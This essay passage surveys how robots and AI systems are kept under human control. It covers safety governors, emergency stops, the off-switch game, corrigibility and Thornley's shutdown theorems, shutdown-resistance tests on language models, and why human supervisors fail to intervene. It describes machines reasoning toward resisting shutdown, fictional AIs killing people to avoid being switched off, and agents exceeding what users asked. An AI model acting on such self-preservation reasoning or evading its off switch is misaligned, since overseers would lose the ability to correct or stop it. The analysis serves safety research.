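The usual objection to Arkin's design is that a monitor can check a distance, such as 3.32 m, but not whether a person is surrendering, because that depends on what the person means by raising their hands, dropping a rifle or lying still. A badly wounded soldier may be unable to do any of these. This kind of failure occurs in *RoboCop*, when a police robot called ED-209 orders a volunteer to drop his gun during a boardroom demonstration. He drops it, but the robot does not register that he has and shoots him.

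Arkin's governor could require good evidence that a person is still fighting before it permits an attack, and otherwise hold fire. That would be a sensible default when waiting puts only the robot at risk, but waiting could also endanger soldiers who depend on it for protection. Slocombe and Dennis point out that a simple governor has to rely on another system's report of the situation. If that system mistakes a surrendering soldier for an attacker, the governor will apply its rule to false information and could permit an attack on the soldier. A governor that understood the situation for itself would be much harder to verify, and ease of verification was the main reason for having a separate governor.

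This objection shows that a governor could not guarantee lawful conduct in war. A proof would need a defined safe set, and nobody can write down the states in which a person has surrendered. A governor could still be useful, though. A veto over strikes on a list of known hospitals would be about as reliable as the list and the robot's navigation, and might save lives even if the governor could recognise nothing else.

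### Geofences and expiring permissions

A list of forbidden places is similar to a geofence, a boundary on a map that a governor stops the robot from crossing. The check is easy because it needs only the robot's position. The boundary does not move, so the warehouse robot could start braking 1.4 m away from it, plus a margin for errors in the robot's estimated position. The geofence does not restrict what the robot does inside it.

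Geofences can also conflict with other safety rules. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft avoids the ground and may cross the boundary. A single system that handled both dangers might find a way to avoid both, but combining the two functions takes more time and money.

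A robot with an expiring permission has to stop when the time runs out unless somebody has renewed the permission, so a broken radio link leaves it idle instead of carrying out old orders. The replicants' lifespan works like such a permission, except that nobody can renew it. Runtime assurance already uses related methods. Some monitors check for a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component and treat a missing signal as a fault, and some governors keep the backup in control until a person has supervised a reset.

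The method needs a safe state for the robot to enter when its permission expires. A warehouse robot can stand still with its brakes on. An aeroplane's backup might fly it in a safe circle, but only until the fuel runs low. A Mars rover's permission would have to outlast any likely break in contact with Earth. A robot that can foresee the deadline has the same reason to secure a renewal as the coffee robot has to stay switched on.

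## The off switch and the robot's reasons to resist it

In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers join the computers of ninety-six billion planets into a single machine and ask it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it answers. Dwar Ev, who turned the machine on, leaps for the switch. The blog post *Favourite relevant SF short story* reprints the closing lines, in which lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

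The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) has no off switch. The United States of North America gives it control of the country's nuclear weapons and deliberately makes the handover irreversible, believing that an unemotional, tamper-proof machine will keep the world safer. People can still cut its communications, and do so when Colossus and its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, begin exchanging ideas too fast for anyone to follow. Each computer then launches a missile at the other's country, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. The governments give in, but thousands of people still die. Later, engineers try to disable the missiles one by one during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates a warhead in its silo and has a missile fired at Los Angeles.

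Dwar Ev is too slow to shut the machine off. The people in *Colossus* have time to unplug a cable, but they cannot accept what the computers do in response.

### Stopping a real robot

Most industrial robots have a red emergency stop button. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors at once.
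- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop under power and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to belong to category 0 or 1, since a machine that still has power might start moving again.

Cutting the power is a good way to stop a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. Springs press the brakes in its joints closed and electricity holds them open, so the arm locks when the power goes off. It may drop whatever it was holding, but it is otherwise safe and needs no computer to stay that way.

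A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls over if someone cuts the power. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 24-kilogram sack dropped from two metres. The robot could land on the person who has just pressed the button on its back.

A category 1 stop would let the robot sit down before it lost power. But sitting down takes time and requires working sensors, motors and balancing software. The person may have pressed the button because that software had gone wrong. A separate, simpler controller could take over, as the backup does in a Simplex system, but engineers would have to show that it could seat the robot from any posture.

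Existing safety standards do not cover robots that may fall when they lose power. In proposing a new standard, ISO noted that its standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that its standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or balance on wheels. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. In mid-2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft under review, while factories were already using such robots. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes.

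### A robot that wants a second opinion

A bolted-down robot arm stops when someone presses its off button, whatever its program is trying to achieve, because it can do nothing about the button. A robot that can reach its own switch usually has a reason to keep people from using it, since staying on helps with almost any task. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have reason to let people turn it off.

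Their robot wants whatever is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind, which is worth U to the person. U is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm, and being switched off is worth 0. The robot can do one of three things:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.
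- It can switch itself off.

If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when it is negative. The value of waiting is therefore E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot decides alone, it has to choose before it knows U, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse:

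E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a household robot is thinking of throwing out a pile of old papers. It is 90 per cent sure that this would help (U = +10), but there is a 10 per cent chance that the papers matter (U = −20).

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Deferring to a faultless person is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The extra 2 points are the loss the person would prevent. The robot leaves its switch alone because the switch is useful to it.

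People make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Failing to press the switch in time also counts as a mistake, and human supervisors are often slow or reluctant to press it.

The limit depends heavily on how sure the robot is:

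| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Best it can do alone | Deferring to a faultless person | Robot defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0, by switching itself off | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot completely certain of what a person wants will defer only to someone who never errs. This is sometimes desirable. They say a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong would also stop an adult from switching it off.

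The argument also requires the person's decision to depend on U. If a faulty switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 3.5 instead of 7, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch. A helpful robot therefore has reason to protect its switch from accidental triggers, such as lightning or a cat, and someone has to make sure it can distinguish these from its owner.

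Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a robot as uncertain as possible lowers its usefulness, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss is steeper when the robot has many actions to choose from. Its uncertainty should match how little it knows.

Their model has one round, and the robot's only evidence of the person's wishes is whether the person presses the switch. They acknowledge that a robot with another source of evidence might disable the switch, learn what it wanted to know and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the robot and the person know the same things, and finds that giving either of them more information can make the robot defer more or less. If the robot can see that the papers are mouldy and its owner in the next room cannot, the owner may stop it for a sensible but mistaken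 reason. Smitha Milli and others have studied whether a robot should obey an order that it believes to be mistaken.

A larger difficulty is that the robot in the game already has the goal of doing what is good for the person. The coffee robot, whose only goal is coffee, would learn nothing relevant to that goal from a person's attempt to switch it off. The game describes a goal that would make a robot accept correction, but not how to give a robot that goal.

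### Learning to avoid the switch

A robot that learns by trial and error could come to evade its off switch without knowing what a switch is. Suppose it earns 6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching one from the yard, but a person stops half of its trips to the yard because of rain. A trip then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. If it happened to go out while nobody was watching, it would earn the full 10 and learn to go out unwatched instead.

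Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University took up this problem in a 2016 paper on "safely interruptible" agents. Myers, in *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes their aim, that a learning agent "will not learn to prevent (or seek!) being interrupted". The solution concerns how the robot scores the step of going outside:

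- From what actually happened next, the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- From the best thing it could have done next, the score is 10.

Programs that score their steps in the second way are called off-policy learners. Orseau and Armstrong showed that such a program can learn the behaviour it would have learned uninterrupted, as long as the interruptions are not too frequent. The robot still values the yard at 10, and nothing in its experience teaches it to treat the person as an obstacle.

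The robot also doesn't learn to stay inside when it rains. Someone will have to turn it back on every wet day, because the method deliberately discards the information that the off-switch game relies on. Discarding it is reasonable if an interruption means "not now", but wasteful if it means "never do that". The method also affects only what the robot learns from experience. A robot that could plan ahead and knew what the button did might still conclude that it would benefit from disabling it.

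### Corrigibility and the balancing bonus

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong called a machine that accepts correction "corrigible" and set four conditions for it, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The machine should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair safety measures that break, and should preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops. Most later work has focused on shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) defends this focus by arguing that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

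One approach is to reward the machine for being switched off. The coffee robot had a 95 per cent chance of success if it stayed on and a 20 per cent chance if it was switched off, so a bonus worth 75 points for being switched off would make the two equally attractive. At 70 points it would still have a reason to resist, and at 80 it would try to get itself switched off. If the coffee machine broke and the robot's chance of success while on fell to 60 per cent, the right bonus would fall to 40. Armstrong proposed a correcting term that adjusts to such changes.

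Even a perfect adjustment only makes the robot indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and colleagues found their machine would at best have no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to disable its switch, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one, so it fails the third condition.

Other researchers would instead make shutdown the machine's main goal. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a version in which people keep the switch out of the machine's reach and give it useful work as a secondary goal. The machine does the work if it is too weak to get at the switch, and shuts itself down if it is strong enough to break out, which the article compares to a pressure valve. But a machine with this goal might also discover that it can get people to shut it down quickly by frightening them.

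### Three theorems about usefulness

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the difficulty is general. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He proves three theorems about agents that meet some modest-looking conditions, such as not having circular preferences.

The first theorem applies to an agent that does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. If the agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will try to keep it that way. If it prefers to be shut down, it will try to cause the shutdown.

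According to the second, a useful agent will nearly always have such a preference. Thornley imagines a robot that discovers facts and can have a short or long life, with 0 to 5 discoveries in either. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is exactly indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, adding one fact to either life would make it prefer that life. At most 6 of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one can be ties, so the robot has a reason to interfere with the button in at least 30.

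The third theorem is about patience. Suppose the robot prefers 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow to 5 on both days, and prefers 5 on both days to 5 today followed by shutdown. It must then prefer 4 today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to stay on tomorrow. An agent that never sacrificed anything today for tomorrow would avoid this result, but it would be of little use.

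### A robot that does not mind when it stops

The second theorem assumes that the robot either prefers one of any two options or finds them exactly equal. People often do neither. Someone may waver between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still waver when the mint has chocolate chips in it, although they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training machines to have a similar gap in their preferences. The agent should have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent.

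He illustrates the effect with an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting costs it one paperclip but makes early shutdown much less likely:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A POST agent compares only outcomes in which it stops at the same time. If it is going to stop early, allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0, and if it is going to stop late, 3 instead of 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, and the agent places no value on changing when it stops, so it does not resist, even though nobody has managed to give it a sensible goal.

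Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one would still have a reason not to resist shutdown. In practice, early and late shutdown are both possible whether or not the agent resists, so it is choosing between two mixtures of the same lifespans, and what it would lose by resisting decides the choice. This answers the worry that such an agent would choose at random and resist half the time.

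The rule therefore forbids resistance only when resisting uses up resources. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since it takes time and energy, but he discusses some exceptions. In one, the agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient, which people can guard against by having several buttons. A more troubling exception is an agent that treats its own survival as evidence of its power. It reasons that if it resists and is still running, it must be strong enough to make 10 paperclips later instead of 2. Resisting then looks better if shutdown comes late, and the rule no longer forbids it. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, this raises its chance of surviving only from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. The reply is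 ingenious, but I would not want a safety case to depend on a machine drawing exactly that inference.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested the training in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). The agent plays the same situation many times and earns less each time it repeats a length of life it has already chosen, so it learns to vary the length while still doing as well as it can within each one. After training two small language models, the researchers gave them a new kind of problem, in which the models could pay to delay shutdown. The average probability of paying fell from 62 to 30 per cent in one model and from 42 to 23 per cent in the other. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the problems before training and on 1 per cent or fewer afterwards. The effect thus carried over to problems unlike those in the training, but it fell well short of the "never" in Thornley's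 proof. One of the models also generalized too far and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delay would have been better at every length.

A robot might also build other robots that do resist shutdown. Thornley points out that the robot could most easily make a copy of itself, which would be just as neutral, and that making a different kind would require a training process that people could watch for. But according to the reply to this worry in a discussion of the 2026 experiments, POST by itself gives no guarantee against it.

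### Whether the price is worth paying

Thorstad objects that a POST agent gives up too much. In one example, an agent collecting coins can press a button that extends its life from two steps to five and brings a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent presses it, but a POST agent does so only half the time, and would press it no more often if the longer life offered a thousand coins. Cullen and her co-authors know this, and score their agents only against the best result possible for the length of life chosen, because an agent that prefers longer lives might resist shutdown.

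Outside such puzzles, Thornley's agent would not toss a coin, and it could still plan ahead. Given a choice between earning its user $1 now and $3 later, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in between, it can wait for the $3. But it will not give up anything to keep itself running. If running out of power for good counts as shutdown, a Mars rover with these preferences would have no reason of its own to save energy for the winter, and the team on Earth would have to order it to.

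Thorstad's other objection is that the theorems describe a robot that nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog wants to eat disgusting things it finds in the street, but drops them when told to. A request to shut down can similarly change a robot's mind. The request is evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game, and a robot that cares about people's wishes will also care whether it has defied them. Such a robot is not indifferent to tampering with its button, so the first theorem does not apply to it.

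Thornley considered training robots to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be sure the training had worked. Whether an action counts as resisting depends on what people want. A robot that avoids shutdown by deceiving its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by doing a good job is not, and a robot could learn that distinction imperfectly. Thorstad replies that a robot that obeys imperfectly is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He is right about catastrophes, which are his subject. But a warehouse robot that ignores one request in a thousand could still crush somebody, and Thornley's doubt is enough reason to worry about that kind of accident.

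*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests combining the machine's uncertainty in the off-switch game with the incomplete preferences that Thornley recommends. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person whose wishes it does not fully know.

### Resistance in language models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous because they told the models both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in the models they tried. A small replication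 published by BlueDot found the same in one model, whose rate of resistance fell from about 15 per cent to zero in 100 runs.

The reply makes a drive for self-preservation a less likely explanation, but HAL's malfunction also began with two instructions that nobody had ranked. Researchers can reword a prompt and rerun the test, but someone shouting at a robot that is about to reverse over a colleague has only one attempt and is unlikely to phrase the command carefully.

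## Human supervisors and why they fail to intervene

Even if a robot accepts being switched off, a supervisor still has to notice that something is wrong, decide to switch it off and do so in time. A supervisor who managed each step 90 per cent of the time would prevent only about 73 per cent of accidents (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

### Approving and watching

Some supervisors must approve each action before the machine takes it, as at step 5 of the ten-step ladder of automation. Others only watch and can veto an action, as at step 6. The difference matters most when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor falls asleep, a robot that needs approval for each action waits, while one that acts unless vetoed carries on.

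Approval therefore looks safer, but it takes a lot of attention. A robot that picks 600 items an hour would need an answer every six seconds, and its supervisor would soon approve requests without looking. Users of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as reorganising files or booking travel, already have this problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of damage by such agents and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had approved everything in advance because otherwise they would have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

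With experience, people often move from approving an agent's actions to watching them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt them more often. This may be a sensible way to save attention for the moments that need it, provided users notice those moments.

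### Noticing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers of automated industrial plants who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is watching for rare faults, but experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

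An automatic alarm can watch for faults better than a human supervisor can, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made operators keep a log of the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A good controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If one of a robot's wheel motors is wearing out, the steering program may compensate so well that the robot drives straight until the motor fails. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, although gradual decline is usually considered a virtue in people.

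Supervisors may not notice their own lapses either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) includes a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. If the finding holds more widely, employers cannot rely on supervisors to say when they need a break.

### Deciding

A supervisor who has noticed a problem still has to work out what to do about it. This requires an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to prepare this way.

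Intervening also takes skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. As the machine improves, its supervisor gets less practice and the remaining cases get harder. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned in years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

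The supervisor also cannot check the machine's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the owner bought the machine because it makes better decisions than people do.

She suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or regular practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training. At one plant she knew of, the night shift had found its own solution by switching the process to manual, so managers had to be there at night to prevent it.

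*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper reports no new experiment and relies on other people's research. Some of that research is directly about supervision. For example, experienced programmers who oversaw coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is less direct, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this research finds that people rely on AI too heavily. That does not show that supervising makes people worse at supervising, though Bainbridge's point about unused skills makes it plausible.

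Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train systems on users' approval. If tired users approve any summary that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, and the system's next version will be harder to check.

Bad approvals also occur in short experiments, so fatigue cannot be their only cause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately approved 96 of the 238 actions that exceeded the user's request, or 40 per cent.

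A second group in the experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group let through about 60 per cent of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, 133 had a participant's explicit approval.

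Approving actions one at a time still stopped most of the excessive actions, and the agent completed most of its required work. These supervisors mostly erred by approving actions they should have refused, whereas the person in the off-switch game was equally likely to make either mistake. The participants, who had nothing of their own at stake, might have been more careful with their own money.

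Clearer displays can make supervision worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested several designs on small groups and found that displays emphasising the overall process instead of each step increased people's overreliance on the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend changing the job as well as the display. Supervisors could record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, take turns, and regularly do the underlying work themselves. Employers could also plant known errors to test whether anyone catches them.

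Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers could avoid most of this problem by telling supervisors that some errors are tests and revealing each one straight afterwards. With a robot, they would have to plant the error in a recording or a simulation, because a deliberate error by a real robot could injure someone.

### Switching off a robot that pleads

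Even a supervisor who has decided to stop a robot may hesitate. Christoph Bartneck, Michel van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *"Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!" Switching Off a Robot*, tested this with an experiment based on HAL's disconnection in *2001*. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of guessing a sequence of colours, with help from a 38-centimetre robot that had a movable face. The robot gave either clever or stupid advice, and was either polite or pushy. Participants knew that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality.

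When an experimenter told participants over a walkie-talkie to switch off the robot, it begged them not to. The switch was a dial, and turning it slowed the robot's speech, as happens to HAL. Turning it back sped the speech up again.

All 38 participants whose results the researchers analysed switched the robot off, but some took much longer than others:

| Robot | Participants | Average time to switch it off |
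|---|---|---|
| Clever and agreeable | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Stupid and agreeable | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever and disagreeable | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Stupid and disagreeable | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all the delay came before participants touched it. The groups were very small, and times varied widely within them. Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results "with great care". They excluded 11 of the original 49 participants, mostly because a software error made the game too easy.

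Some people will leave a robot on if it objects to being switched off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Aike Horstmann, Nikolai Bock and colleagues had 85 people plan a week and play a question game with a Nao robot. A voice from a loudspeaker then said, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The robot asked 43 of the participants not to, saying it was afraid of the dark, and 13 of them left it on. Of the 42 whose robot stayed silent, one did.

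Eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had simply been given a free choice. Participants who switched the robot off waited an average of 10 seconds before trying if it objected, and 4.7 seconds if it did not. The longest delays followed a businesslike conversation, in which the robot had shown no emotion until it objected. Horstmann and colleagues had expected more hesitation after a friendly conversation, and suggest that the robot's sudden show of emotion confused people.

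The optional wording probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Bartneck's participants all followed an instruction, while Horstmann's were given an invitation that they rated, on average, about halfway between a request and a free choice. A supervisor whose job is to stop the robot is closer to Bartneck's participants.

Neither experiment put anybody in danger. Horstmann's participants had no reason to hurry, but in the extra five seconds they took, a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s would travel more than 10 metres. Almost all of them were students, and most of Bartneck's participants had some connection with his university. The experiments show that a plea can delay people or change their minds when waiting does no harm, but they cannot show how long someone would hesitate with a colleague in the robot's path.

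Some participants in Horstmann's experiment also had practical trouble switching the robot off. They had to hold its button down, and of the 71 who tried, 35 needed more than one attempt. Eleven needed help from the experimenter.

A robot can affect people without speaking. In *It was Tragic* (2025), Agam Oberlender and Hadas Erel had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm followed their movements as if interested. The students then switched the arm off. For half of them, all its motors lost power at once and it collapsed. Of these 20 students, 17 described it in terms such as "dying". For the other 20, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and only three described this negatively. Most said it had gone to sleep.

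Oberlender and Erel recommend that designers plan how a robot shuts down, which seems right for the end of a working day. In an emergency, a slow shutdown could waste time that a person in danger needs. It also might not make people quicker to use the switch. The students found the folding arm more likeable, intelligent and alive, and Bartneck's participants hesitated longest over a robot that was likeable and intelligent. The 2025 study did not measure hesitation, and because each student switched the arm off only once, it does not show whether people would get used to the collapse.

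### Two seconds to veto

A supervisor may be awake, trained and willing to press the button, and still have no real control. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, for example, is part of the system but doesn't control it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for real control, which they call tracking and tracing. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, but meant their account to cover cars and other machines too.

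Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human moral reasons in a situation, and would behave differently if these were different. One example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well by relying on the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. That person need not be present when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

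Suppose a warehouse robot shows its next move on a screen and makes it two seconds later unless a supervisor presses a button. The robot is about to enter an aisle where somebody is kneeling. If the supervisor takes half a second to see the message, a second to find the aisle on a camera and half a second to reach the button, they have no time left to decide whether to stop the robot. The supervisor could save time by vetoing every move the screen marks in red, but would then be reacting to the colour without checking whether anyone is in the aisle.

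The system as a whole could still meet the tracking condition if the robot had a governor that reliably detected people and stopped for them. The governor would then protect the person in the aisle, and the veto would add almost no protection.

The system could also meet the tracing condition without the supervisor, if a manager who chose the two-second delay understood how little a person could do in that time and accepted responsibility for the result. The condition fails when nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the warehouse, the engineer might know that two seconds is too short but assume that the supervisor will cope, while the supervisor accepts the duty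 without knowing how the robot chooses its moves.

Supervisors can also have responsibilities before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who normally let an automatic system avoid a mid-air collision but can override it. A pilot should check beforehand, or rely on others to have checked, that the system will allow the right action in an emergency. By the same reasoning, a warehouse supervisor who tried the veto, found it useless and told nobody would share the blame for an accident, but a temporary worker who started that morning would not.

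Their account is more useful for detecting missing control than for measuring how much there is. It does not specify whose reasons the system should track or how reliably, so two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about the warehouse. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions.

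For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge says the response must be automatic, whatever it costs, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built. The warehouse robot can safely stand still, so its owner could instead require a supervisor's approval before it acts, rather than rely on a veto. A slow response would then delay a delivery instead of leaving a colleague injured.

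### Taking the blame

If the robot hits the person in the aisle, people may still blame the supervisor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a supervisor to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the supervisor protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

In March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking, were disabled while that software was driving. But video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and the press soon turned its attention to the driver. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

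Elish argues that blaming the nearest person hides the decisions of people who had at least as much control, without claiming that operators in such cases are blameless. The safety driver should have been watching the road, but her job was the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought nobody could do well for long, and she was not the one who had disabled the brakes.

The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is less clear-cut. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, but argues that their training and the cockpit's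 design had left them badly prepared to use it.

She also points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A similar rule for the warehouse robot would clear its manufacturer as long as the supervisor had the promised two seconds, even if nobody could intervene that quickly.

People do not always blame the operator when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. The warehouse supervisor would be easier to blame, because anyone who read the robot's log would see that a warning had appeared and nobody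 had pressed the button.

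## Licences, registers and legal powers to shut machines down

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the law restrains artificial intelligences with a Turing Registry that keeps track of them, an international police force that watches for any that grow too clever, and a device attached to each one that can destroy it. Angry Bear's *Neuromancer* (2025) reprints a passage in which the recorded mind of a dead hacker says that every AI has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". The police will wipe an AI as soon as it looks for ways to make itself smarter, whether or not it has harmed anyone. *Neuromancer by William Gibson* (Shepherd, 2011) quotes the hero, a hacker called Case, explaining that the cleverest AIs are only as clever as the police allow.

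All three restraints fail. Wintermute, an AI owned by a rich family's company, wants to merge with its other half, which the law forbids. It hires Case and others to break the locks. Registration doesn't help, since nobody is hiding Wintermute's existence. The dead hacker points out that it would be hard to distinguish the company's moves from the AI's own, so the police can't easily tell when to fire. Three agents arrest Case, but Wintermute kills them with gardening machines, and the two halves merge before anybody uses the shotgun.

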